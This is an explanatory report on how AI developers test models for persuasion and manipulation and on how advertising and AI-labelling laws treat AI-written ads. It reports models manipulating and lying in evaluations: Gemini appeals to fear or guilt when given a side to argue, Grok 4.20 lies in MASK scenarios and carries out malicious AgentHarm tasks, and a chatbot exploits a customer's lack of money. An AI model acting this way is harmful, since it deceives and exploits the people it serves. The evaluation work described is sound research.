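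Google DeepMind runs a smaller version of this test before it releases a model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one with 610 people. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gives a highest odds ratio of 3.6 for changes in belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. If the cards convince 35 people in 100, an odds ratio of 3.6 means that the model convinces about 66. The company judged the result to be below its "alert threshold", the level that prompts a closer look at the risk. The model card doesn't state the threshold, so outsiders can't tell how close the model came.

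Elon Musk's company xAI uses a much cheaper test without human participants. In MakeMeSay, one model has 15 turns to trick another into saying a secret codeword. The first model must not say the word before the other does, and it loses if the other model guesses the word. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4.20 won 8% of games against a version of Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. From this poor result on a simple test, the company concludes that Grok 4.20 poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion.

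That conclusion is weak because winning the codeword game requires steering a conversation towards a word, which involves no evidence, emotion or change of belief. Other language models have out-persuaded champion debaters in experiments with real people, and the game can't show whether Grok could do the same.

### Does a model manipulate when nobody asks it to?

Google DeepMind also had a language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics:

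- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- blaming or demeaning an outside group
- casting doubt on other people and institutions, such as the news media
- casting doubt on the user's own perception.

Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to do so, and in 8.8% when only given a side to argue. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on outside groups were the most common.

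Gemini still had a secret goal in the test that produced the 8.8% rate, so that rate does not describe an ordinary assistant. The researchers also ran simulated conversations in which another model played the participant. The tactics appeared in 22.3% of Gemini's replies when it had a side to argue and in 1.9% when its job was to help the user decide. Giving Gemini a side made manipulation about twelve times as common, although nobody had asked it to manipulate. A sales assistant always has a side, so the 1.9% rate is a poor guide to how one would behave.

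*Emergent Persuasion* (2025) describes a test of whether a model tries to persuade users without being told to. A simulated user doubts a claim, and the researchers check whether the model tries to convince the user of it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, made no attempts on plainly harmful topics, even when the researchers altered its internal activity to give it an "evil", flattering or hallucinating persona. This is mildly reassuring, but the model is old and far weaker than current ones.

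*DarkBench* (2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of "dark pattern", a term for design tricks that steer users against their interests. The six include flattery and tactics for keeping people in the conversation. Other models judged the answers. The rates of dark patterns can help compare models, but they don't measure how often users meet them in ordinary conversations, because every prompt was meant to provoke one.

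### Will a model write deceptive copy on request?

Developers usually test refusals with openly harmful requests. xAI gave Grok 4.20 several thousand of them in six languages, and a separate model judged whether it helped. It helped with almost none of them, but it looked much less safe when asked to act rather than talk. It failed to refuse 30% of requests in AgentHarm, a test that asks models to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment.

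Grok 4.20 was also easier to misuse than Grok 4 through its system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a chatbot. When these instructions encouraged misuse, it complied in 32% of test scenarios, compared with 16% for Grok 4. xAI describes this as a side effect of following system prompts better. That improvement would also make a model more useful to honest companies.

None of these figures covers deceptive advertising specifically. xAI trains its models to refuse requests with "a clear intent to violate the law", and a request for advertising copy seldom shows its intent. Suppose a phone plays video for 20 hours on one charge, and its maker sends one of these invented requests:

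1. "Write an ad for our phone, which plays 40 hours of video on one charge."
2. "Our phone plays 20 hours of video, but write an ad that says 40."

Both requests produce the same false advertisement. A model should refuse the request that admits the lie, but it cannot recognize the other as dishonest without checking the phone. A refusal test can therefore measure whether a model knowingly helps to deceive, but a seller who also lies to the model will still get the false advertisement.

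*It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) introduces the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), one of two academic tests that focus on persuasion. One model is asked to convince another, which plays a person, of a claim that may be harmless or harmful. The simulated person's belief in the claim starts between 0 and 20 out of 100. A judge model then classifies whether the persuader's latest message is an attempt to persuade, and the test can also detect refusals. The researchers count attempts because even a failed one can signal harm.

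The APE measures whether a model tries to persuade, regardless of how, so a calm argument for a harmful claim and a frightening one both count as attempts. This suits its purpose of testing whether models will argue for dangerous things, but it can't show whether a model would sell a harmless product dishonestly.

*LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) uses a test called PersuSafety. The researchers gave eight models unethical persuasion tasks and counted how many each one failed to refuse. They then looked for unethical strategies in the conversations that went ahead. Some of the simulated targets had been given particular vulnerabilities.

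Models are harder to compare on the strategies they use than on how often they refuse, because each model's strategies can be observed only on the tasks it accepted. A model that refuses the worst tasks may use milder tactics than one that accepts everything, simply because its remaining tasks are milder. To compare tactics fairly, researchers would need to look only at tasks that both models accepted.

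A good refusal test for advertising would use matched pairs of requests, one for an emotional advertisement based on true facts and one for the same advertisement with a claim that the prompt says is false. Models should write the first and refuse the second. Refusing both would also be a failure, because it would penalize charities and honest companies for appealing to feelings.

### How reliable are model judges?

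Model judges are good at obvious cases and poor at borderline ones. Google DeepMind's judge was right 94.8% of the time on clear examples that experts had labeled, but its accuracy was the 57% mentioned earlier on a set meant to be difficult. That set consisted of replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, and none were obviously innocent.

Even with this good result, the judge may raise many false alarms. Its precision and recall on the clear examples imply that it wrongly flagged about 5% of the non-manipulative ones. If it made that mistake equally often in the real conversations, roughly half of the 8.8% of replies it flagged would not be manipulative. Its error rate there was probably lower, because it flagged only 1.9% of replies in the simulated conversations where Gemini was just helping the user. But with rates this low, a small difference between models could easily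 come from the judge's errors.

The judge agreed with experts more closely than ordinary raters did, and the researchers take this as a sign that it has learned a more stable idea of manipulation. The evidence is thin, because the experts labeled only a small number of the hard cases. Agreement with the experts was also too low to establish the right answers, at 0.15 for the judge and −0.05 for the ordinary raters, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

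### Do manipulative tactics work?

An attempt to manipulate often has no effect. In the policy conversations, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when its prompt called for them, but it changed about as many minds. Google DeepMind also found that Gemini 3 Pro used the tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro but was not measurably more persuasive.

Some tactics may backfire. People were less likely to come to agree with Gemini when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked outside groups or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not adjust them for the number of comparisons they made. Gemini may also have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Randomly telling the model to use one tactic at a time would show whether the tactics caused these differences.

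Counting attempts is still worthwhile because a guilt trip that fails on most people may work on someone who is lonely or in debt, and few experiments include enough such people to detect the effect. It is also much cheaper because it requires no human participants. But a low count doesn't show that a model is harmless. Gemini, given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive, got 62% of the people who had preferred the other investment fund to switch.

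### What happens when the facts are false?

Most of these tests would miss a persuasive lie if it were told calmly enough. King defines beneficial persuasion as using facts and evidence to help people choose in their own interest, and harmful manipulation as exploiting "emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities" to trick them. Her example contrasts an AI that gives someone facts about a medical decision with one that uses fear. It doesn't cover an AI that gives false information or one that gives a frightening but accurate warning.

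The list of eight tactics handles some of these cases. It counts an appeal to fear only if the model exaggerates or invents a danger, so an accurate warning should not be flagged. But the judge can't apply this rule from the wording alone, because it depends on how large the danger really is. The list also has no entry for false or selective evidence in general. One of the policies in the study was police use of facial recognition. If Gemini had invented a city where the technology cut crime by half, the judge would have little reason to flag the claim, because it wouldn't frighten, rush or blame anyone.

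This is a serious gap, because AI's persuasiveness in politics seems to come from factual claims, even when many of them are wrong. The eight tactics also don't cover the bookshop chatbots' flat descriptions of rival books.

MASK, another test xAI uses, catches some lies. It puts a model in a situation where it has a reason to lie, then compares its answer with the belief it states when asked separately. Grok 4.20 lied in 27% of cases and Grok 4 in 43%. MASK doesn't count sincere mistakes or true statements that leave out something important, though either can mislead a buyer.

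Researchers could close much of this gap by asking participants factual questions after the conversation. Someone who has talked to an honest sales assistant should know more about the phone's battery than before, whether the pitch was dry or moving. If people come away more confident and less accurate, the model has misled them, whatever tactics it used. Comparing participants with people who read balanced information instead of one-sided cards would also help.

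### What do developers' safety frameworks cover?

The main developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they check for in new models. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework that September. The April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, in a way that could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory because the research is new. In October, its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still covered manipulation, alongside cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

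OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped persuasion, which an early version had tracked as one of four categories of risk. When it announced the change, OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating misuse. It explained less clearly why it had dropped the category.

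Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, found only one technical reason for the change. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, he reads the framework as covering only harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable". He accepts that a company can leave out harms it could fix after they begin, but argues that persuasion might be impossible to undo or stop once it starts. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), suggested that OpenAI may now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its own existing rules.

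Google DeepMind also thinks the harm would develop slowly. It cites this and society's ability to defend itself as reasons not to recommend very costly security for highly manipulative models, but it still tests whether models can manipulate people. Testing seems the better choice, because a company that doesn't measure manipulation is unlikely to notice if the harm starts to develop faster. The evidence on reversibility is also mixed. Most of AI's effect on political opinions fades within months, but people don't recover money they have paid to fraudsters.

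OpenAI may have to assess manipulation under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which addresses harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* summarizes how the company manages major risks under that code.

xAI keeps the category too. Its stated concern is that models with superhuman powers of manipulation could run large disinformation campaigns or damage society's ability to work out what is true.

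Deceptive marketing mostly falls outside these frameworks because they address severe harm. A chatbot that talked a million shoppers into overpaying by $20 each would cost them $20 million, but it might still be far below Google DeepMind's threshold. The company's study of manipulation also covers only conversations with the model. It leaves out people who use a model to write misleading material for others, which is how a dishonest advertiser would normally use one.

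## When does an AI-written advertisement break the rules on deception or manipulation?

In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, an advertisement breaks the law if it is likely to mislead ordinary buyers about something that affects their decision, whether a person or a language model wrote it. Manipulation without deception is much harder to punish. An advertisement that plays on hope, fear or guilt is usually lawful unless it also misleads people, puts heavy pressure on them or exploits someone vulnerable.

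### Deception in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. In a policy statement that still guides its cases, the FTC (1983) set three conditions for deception:

1. A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead people. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead people who are acting reasonably. If an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers a reasonable member of that group.
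3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

The claim "Plays 40 hours of video on one charge" meets all three conditions if the phone plays only 20. Buyers can't test the battery beforehand, so they can reasonably believe the figure. The FTC presumes that explicit claims are material because a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers don't care about.

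True statements can be deceptive too, because the FTC judges the impression the whole advertisement leaves. "Up to 40 hours of battery life" could be unlawful if it is true only with the screen off. A footnote might not help, since many people read only the headline. But advertisers don't have to disclose everything a buyer would like to know, only what is needed to keep the advertisement from misleading.

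The FTC generally ignores puffery, which is exaggeration so obvious that ordinary buyers don't take it seriously. It also ignores most subjective claims about things like taste or appearance. "The phone you'll fall in love with" (an invented line) is therefore safe. But the FTC objected to a seller calling its television antenna an "electronic miracle" because, alongside the seller's other grossly exaggerated claims, the phrase would help convince people that the antenna was better than its rivals.

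Most aspirational copy, such as "For people who finish what they start", is safe for the same reason as puffery. The risk begins when an advertisement goes beyond an aspiration, such as succeeding in business, and promises a specific result, such as a profit, because that is a factual claim. Advertisements for diets and business opportunities often do this. In 2025 the FTC sued Air AI, a company that sold "conversational AI" as a replacement for customer service staff. In *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, Mufarrige (2026) says the FTC alleges that customers neither earned the promised profits nor made back what they had paid.

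### Evidence before publication

American advertisers must also have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim before they publish it. Under the FTC's 1984 policy, a company that publishes a claim without evidence breaks the law even if the claim turns out to be true, although the FTC often decides not to pursue such cases. Even the honest 20-hour line would be unlawful if the advertiser had no good reason to believe the figure.

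How much evidence a company needs depends on the product, the harm a false claim could do, the cost of testing and what experts consider reasonable. If an advertisement mentions a level of proof, with a phrase such as "tests prove" or "doctors recommend", the company must have at least that level of proof.

A company that publishes AI-written copy without reading it may make claims it can't support. For example, a phone maker might ask a model for a livelier version of "Plays 20 hours of video" and get back "Lab tests prove it: 20 hours of video". The figure is the same, but the maker now needs lab tests to back it up. Such changes are harder to catch in large campaigns. The online retailer described earlier sent its customers nearly 2.7 million different AI-written notifications, far more than its staff could sensibly check one by one. It would be more practical to restrict the model to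 a list of claims the company has already verified.

### When does pressure become unfair?

Unfairness is a separate offense from deception and doesn't require a false belief. The FTC adopted a test for it in 1980, which Congress later wrote into the statute. Under that test, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits.

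Emotional impact alone "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair", according to the FTC's 1980 statement. The FTC's examples of unfair pressure are far more extreme than an upsetting advertisement. In one, a company's workers dismantled people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners agreed to buy parts or services. In another, a dance studio's salesmen would not let customers leave the room until they had signed a contract.

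The FTC recognizes that a seller can exert undue influence over highly susceptible people, for example by promoting fraudulent cures to cancer patients. But it admitted that undue influence in advertising is hard to define, so it limited itself to practices that resemble coercion and cause significant injury. The phone advertisement about the daughter who calls for help falls far short of that standard, since readers can scroll past it.

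Small losses can count as substantial if enough people suffer them. The chatbot imagined in the last section, which talked a million shoppers into overpaying by $20 each, could therefore satisfy the injury part of the FTC's test. It would be harder to show that shoppers could not reasonably have avoided the loss by comparing prices. Hiding the sales pitch would strengthen the FTC's case, because people can't guard against a pitch they don't recognize.

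### European and British rules

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, bans misleading statements, misleading omissions and aggressive practices. The usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful. If the practice is likely to affect mainly a group that is vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity, and the trader could foresee this, the test is how it would affect an average member of that group. The directive allows exaggeration that nobody is meant to take literally. Authorities can require a trader to prove a factual claim, and can treat it as false if the trader doesn't.

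The directive addresses pressure more clearly than American law does. A practice is aggressive if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair someone's freedom of choice, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure. One relevant factor is whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the person's judgment.

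That rule fits chatbots better than ordinary advertisements, because customers often tell a chatbot about their misfortunes, while a billboard can't single out people who are short of money. In the earlier experiment, the chatbot used a customer's lack of money to push a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. A real airline that did this could be exerting undue influence.

The directive also lists practices that are always unfair, including materially inaccurate claims about the risk to the safety of buyers or their families if they don't buy the product. The daughter advertisement comes close, but it is worded as a question rather than a claim. Adding an invented statistic about children who came to harm because a parent's phone was dead would almost certainly break the rule.

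The United Kingdom kept similar rules after it left the EU and has since moved them into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The Competition and Markets Authority can now fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court.

British advertisements must also follow an industry code, which the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) enforces. The code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publication, but permits obvious exaggeration. It also forbids causing fear or distress without a justifiable reason, and even justified fear must not be excessive. An advertisement can therefore break the code without making a false claim or injuring a customer. The ASA can't impose fines, but it can have an advertisement withdrawn and refer persistent offenders to the authorities.

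### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws that specifically bans manipulation by AI. The ban took effect in February 2025 and applies only if all of these conditions are met:

- An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
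- As a result, someone makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. It also applies only when the system distorts behavior and causes significant harm. The maximum fine for breaking either ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

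Few advertisements would meet these conditions. The false battery claim is deceptive and could change someone's decision, but buying a phone with a disappointing battery is hardly significant harm. It is also doubtful whether an AI system "uses" a technique when a company copies the system's text onto a poster. The Act's preamble states that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

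The airline chatbot is a better candidate because it exploits a customer's economic situation during the conversation. Whether a loss of $270 is significant harm probably depends on how poor the customer is. The ordinary consumer rules would be easier to use against the airline, since they don't require significant harm.

### The four phone advertisements

The table shows how the advertisements from the opening section would probably fare.

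| Advertisement | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours of video (true) | Lawful if the maker had evidence beforehand | Lawful, but the maker may have to prove it | Lawful, but the code requires evidence beforehand |
| 40 hours of video (false) | Deceptive | Misleading | Misleading |
| The grandmother's laugh | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| The daughter's call for help | Probably lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but may break the advertising code |

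The false battery claim is easy to condemn because a single test of the phone disproves it, so nobody has to decide what the maker intended or how readers felt. The grandmother line is lawful only because the phone does make clear video calls. If the picture kept freezing, the touching scene would be misleading, since regulators also consider what an advertisement implies.

The ASA couldn't settle the case of the daughter by measurement. It would have to judge whether a small risk justifies that much fear, and reasonable people could disagree. Most of the other rules don't raise this question because they require a false claim, coercion or a serious injury. This leaves a lot of unpleasant advertising legal, but it also protects honest warnings about fire, fraud and disease, which have to frighten people a little to work.

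The answer could change if a model showed the same line only to parents whose child had recently been in an accident. European authorities could then ask whether the company had knowingly exploited the parents' misfortune. In the United States, the narrower audience would affect how the FTC interpreted any implied claim, but the appeal to fear would probably still be lawful on its own.

### Who is responsible when AI writes the lie?

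The FTC's AI cases mostly concern false claims about AI products, not claims written by AI. Examples include the cases against Air AI and Workado, whose AI detector was far less accurate than advertised. The closest the agency has come to a case about AI-written promotion involved Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews.

The FTC brought its case against Rytr in September 2024. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the agency alleged that the tool wrote genuine-sounding reviews from minimal input, and that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of them. A settlement that December banned Rytr from offering any service for generating reviews. A year later, under new leadership and a White House plan to remove burdens on AI, the agency cancelled the settlement.

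The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* says a company can be liable in at least three situations for giving others the means to deceive: when it supplies deceptive marketing material, when it sells something inherently deceptive, or when it knows or has reason to know that a customer will use its product to break the law. According to the order, the complaint against Rytr established none of these. It never alleged that anyone had published the reviews, and it acknowledged that the tool had honest uses, such as drafting a review for a customer to edit.

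The lack of any published fake review was a serious weakness in the original case. But the order also quotes an earlier argument by Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, that the same theory would also apply to makers of pencils and typewriters. That comparison is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent a customer's experience with a product, and the invented experience is what makes a fake review deceptive.

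A company that publishes a model's false claim still can't escape liability by blaming the model. The order includes a promise of continued action against those who use AI to break the law, and a separate FTC rule from 2024 bans fake reviews, including AI-generated ones attributed to customers who don't exist.

The developer's position is less clear when a user admits the lie in the request, as the phone maker in the last section did, because it is uncertain whether a court would treat what a user tells the model as something the developer knows.

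### Does the FTC's 2023 guidance still stand?

The FTC's 2023 guidance on manipulative AI no longer represents current policy, but the law it described hasn't changed. In a blog post called *The Luring Test*, the FTC warned that people tend to trust chatbots too much and that companies could exploit this. The agency said manipulation can be unlawful when it leads people to act against their intended goals. It also said chatbots should clearly separate paid material from the rest of their answers, and people should know if a commercial relationship is steering them to a product.

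Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* cites Wired reports that the FTC removed four years of business guidance in March 2025 and more posts about AI later that year. The March removal appears to have included *The Luring Test*. That post never had the force of law, so deleting it did not make anything legal. A secretly sponsored chatbot could still be deceptive under the 1983 policy, which covers sellers who misrepresent why they are contacting a customer.

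In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which AI companies could be deceiving customers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological purposes. The FTC reasons that people expect objective and accurate answers. The proposal is about ideology, but by the same logic, a chatbot that secretly favors a paying brand would also be deceptive. The public comment period ended in July.

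### What platforms forbid

Advertising platforms have their own rules, and some are stricter than the law:

- **Google** bans misrepresenting who the advertiser is or what it is selling, according to Google's *Advertising policies*. A rule against clickbait that it introduced in 2020 also covers advertisements that use events such as accidents or illness to create fear or guilt and pressure people into acting immediately.
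- **Meta** bans deceptive or exaggerated claims that mislead people about a product's success or health benefits. Meta's *Unacceptable Business Practices* also lists products with functions that don't exist as a common violation.
- **Microsoft** requires third-party verification if an advertiser claims to be "the best", as a company representative explained in MediaPost's *Microsoft, Google, IAS Enforcing AI Ethics*. The FTC would often treat the same words as puffery.
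- **X** bans misleading claims, unrealistic results and clickbait that relies on exaggerated or sensational language. X's *Deceptive & Fraudulent Content* also prohibits leaving out vital information about prices.

Google could reject the daughter advertisement under its clickbait rule, although most of the laws would allow it. A private platform can refuse an advertisement without proving that it harmed anyone.

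Google reviews advertisements with AI modeled on its human reviewers' decisions, and specialists often handle the more complex or serious cases. Meta has more than 15,000 reviewers across all of Facebook, and may require extra identity checks for advertisers who seem suspicious or who advertise in categories that attract scams.

### Why review misses so much

Gurley and Allen (2026), in *Fraudulent Advertising and Account Integrity*, describe how this kind of review fails. On behalf of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, they interviewed seven people who had worked on advertising safety at large platforms. The interviews informed Ofcom's draft code of practice on fraudulent advertising.

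Platforms tend to check only the advertisement and the page it links to, so they can miss a deception two clicks away. Some advertisers submit a harmless version for approval and then replace the advertisement or the page. Customers' reports often come too late, because a counterfeit may take two weeks to arrive, and by then the buyer may be unable to find the advertisement again.

Checking the most viewed advertisements doesn't catch everything. One interviewee explained that illegal sellers want "1000 highly targeted views in 10 minutes" and then disappear. Generative AI adds to the problem because it is easy for fraudsters to use and its output is hard for platforms to detect. An account that impersonates a company with stolen pictures is fairly easy to match to the original, but newly generated pictures may have no original to match.

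Platforms also earn money from the advertisements they are supposed to reject, so strict checks reduce their revenue in the short term. Public targets may not solve this, because a platform can narrow its definition of a violation and report fewer violations. Gurley and Allen suggest giving regulators and auditors the full history of each platform's definitions.

The interviewees thought that repeat offenders were responsible for most fraudulent advertisements, so they recommended making it harder to open new accounts, for instance by verifying addresses and delaying access to large audiences. These measures work however well a model writes, but they are aimed at fraudsters. An established phone maker with a verified address would pass every check and could still exaggerate its phones' battery life.

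### Does manipulation need new rules?

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal keeps the directive's substance but turns it into a regulation that would apply directly in every member state, and adds nearly twenty fairly specific obligations. It is not yet law, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions on it.

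The proposal would ban "dark patterns", including false claims that a product is almost sold out. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) reports that the wider package could bring fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover for cross-border abuses. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that it also covers personalized prices and AI agents that act on people's behalf. She cites the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of their lost time.

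Supporters of new rules argue that general bans are too vague to stop manipulation in practice. A regulator that has to prove undue influence case by case will struggle against systems that hold millions of different conversations. When a specific tactic is banned, companies know in advance what they can't do. The European consumer organization BEUC supports the proposal because it sets clearer limits. Domínguez de Olazábal, who works for the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes it too but thinks it still relies too much on users to protect themselves. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) finds valuable ideas in the proposal but questions its scope and coherence.

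Those who favor relying on existing law argue that it already covers the worst conduct. For example, a false claim that a phone is almost sold out is misleading under the current directive. In a 2024 review, the Commission concluded that the EU's main consumer laws were still sound in principle but were becoming less effective against practices such as dark patterns. New bans could also prohibit honest persuasion, since nobody has found a definition of manipulation that excludes it. In the United States, constitutional protection for truthful advertising would make a broad ban especially hard to defend.

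The FTC's current leaders prefer existing law for another reason. Mufarrige argues that condemning a technology for its potential misuse threatens American AI development. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects Ferguson to stay within established precedent and leave new harms to Congress.

The critics of broad new bans are probably right that another general definition of manipulation would add little. The more serious problem with AI-written advertising is a lack of evidence. If an advertisement makes a false claim about a phone's battery, the public can see the claim and a rival can test the phone. But if a chatbot gives each customer a different pitch, nobody outside the company can see the pattern or the chatbot's instructions. Requiring companies to keep those instructions and a sample of conversations for regulators would make the existing bans much easier to enforce. It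 would also remove the need to decide in advance how much fear or hope an advertisement may contain.

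## What does labelling an advertisement as AI-made achieve?

An AI label shows that AI helped make an advertisement, but not whether the advertisement is honest. Most labeling rules cover realistic images, audio and video, but not written copy. Labels seem to change how people respond, though not always in the same direction. In one study, disclosing AI's role cut an advertisement's clicks by almost a third. But in political experiments, people were more open to opposing arguments when they thought AI had written them.

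### What the laws require

The EU has the broadest rules. The text in the European Commission's *Article 50*, part of the AI Act, has applied since August 2, 2026. Three of its duties matter most to advertisers:

- **Chatbots:** The supplier must make sure people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious.
- **Hidden marks:** The supplier of a generative AI system must mark its output, including text, so that software can recognize it as AI-made.
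- **Deep fakes:** A company that uses AI to make a realistic image, recording or video that would falsely appear authentic must disclose this to the audience.

People can't see the hidden marks, so the labels they see on advertisements come from the rule on deep fakes. Its definition of a deep fake is broader than the everyday one. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), the person or object shown need not exist, as long as it plausibly could. An invented customer can therefore be a deep fake, and so can a product picture that makes the goods look better than they are. Talking mice don't count, because they couldn't plausibly exist. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape counts only if the picture misleads people about the car. Advertisers must consider how the picture would look to the average consumer and to any children or elderly people in the likely audience.

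Most written advertising doesn't need a label. Companies must label AI-written text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, and they are exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines exempt ordinary advertising text and product descriptions, but not claims on subjects such as health, consumer safety and sustainability. For example, "Plays 40 hours of video on one charge" would need no label, while "The battery that can't catch fire" (an invented example) might need one if nobody had reviewed it.

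Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Suppliers of older systems had until December 2 to add the hidden marks, and content made before August needs no label.

New York's law is narrower. Since June 9, 2026, advertisers there have had to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer". The bill published by the New York State Senate (2025) defines this as a digital creation meant to look as if it is giving a visual or audiovisual performance, which excludes written copy. Legislators also excluded audio-only advertisements in a late amendment, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Will There Be a New York Law Requiring Disclosure of AI Use* (2025). The duty depends on whether a synthetic performer appears, not on whether the advertisement misleads anyone, as Croke Fairchild's *New York’s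 Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) explains. It applies only if the advertiser actually knows about the performer. The penalties are small, at $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones, according to McDermott's *New York’s synthetic performer disclosure law*.

California's governor signed a law in September requiring ads to disclose AI-generated performers. The advertising industry had opposed it as a severe burden on ordinary commercial speech, according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

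Pennsylvania's Artificial Intelligence Deceptive Advertising Act takes effect on December 21, 2026. It covers images, video and audio that AI has generated or significantly modified, whether or not they show a person. In May, the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Nick Pisciottano, said in *AI Transparency* (2026) that the bill would also cover text. That month the business lobby PA Chamber (2026) backed an amendment that narrowed the bill and added exemptions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Pennsylvania AI ads law* that the final act exempts text-only content, parody, satire and anything evidently fictional. Courts can impose a fine of up to $3,000.

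Pennsylvania's act requires a label only when synthetic content creates a "false consumer perception" about the nature, origin or authenticity of what is for sale, and it is unclear what counts as one. Loeb & Loeb's *A New AI Disclosure Law from Pennsylvania* (2026) sets out two readings. Any AI-generated picture of a product might count, because people take it for a photograph, or the picture might also have to misrepresent the product. On the second reading, the act would require labels only on advertisements that are probably illegal already, and a label would not make them lawful.

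Under the act, a company can still publish AI-written copy without disclosing that it used AI, but politicians have described the act as much broader than it is. WHYY's *Pa. is taking aim at ‘AI slop’ in advertisements* (2026) quotes Governor Josh Shapiro as saying that any advertisement that uses AI must now make that "crystal clear".

China and India also require labels. Since September 2025, China has required both visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video, according to *AI disclosure label* (Rijo, 2026). The Chinese rules appear to cover text as well, which would make them an exception. India adopted its rules in February 2026, after a draft that would have required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture.

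### What platforms and the industry ask for

Platforms rely partly on what advertisers declare and partly on hidden marks in the files. In July 2026 Google added a setting in which advertisers state whether an advertisement contains AI-made material. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Ads Requires Disclosure For AI-Generated Content* that the new labels extend to material made with other companies' tools. Google automatically flags anything made with its own tools, whatever the advertiser declares. It also added a "How this ad was made" panel, but few people are likely to see it because it is in the advertisement's menu.

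Microsoft followed in September. Adegbola (2026), in *Microsoft Advertising sets rules for AI-generated ads*, reports that Microsoft's advertisers must disclose synthetic content and preserve the data that records where a file came from. It is unclear whether either company's rule applies to written copy.

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade body, published the second version of its voluntary framework in August. Its central test, according to Rijo (2026) in *AI ad labels cut click-through 31.5%, IAB framework cites NYU study*, is whether AI creates a material risk of misleading people about what they are seeing, hearing or interacting with. Under the framework, a shop that generates a picture of a sofa instead of photographing one should label the picture, but a supplement company that puts a real photograph of its product in an AI-generated kitchen doesn't need a label. Chatbots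 that simulate human conversation should carry the words "AI-powered". Headlines, slogans and product descriptions generally need no label.

Suppose the phone maker from earlier sections uses AI to make five advertisements. The table shows which of them would probably need a label.

| Advertisement | EU | New York | Pennsylvania | IAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only: "Plays 40 hours of video on one charge" (false) | No | No | No | Usually no |
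| A real photograph of the phone on an AI-generated beach | No | No | Probably not | No |
| A realistic AI-generated presenter who accurately lists the phone's features | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| An AI-generated picture in which the phone looks thinner than it is | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A cartoon mouse that sings about the phone | No | No | No | No |

Most of these rules require a label on the accurate presenter, but none require one on the lie about the battery. The rules were not meant to sort true advertisements from false ones, so a shopper who takes the label as a warning will trust the false advertisement over the accurate one.

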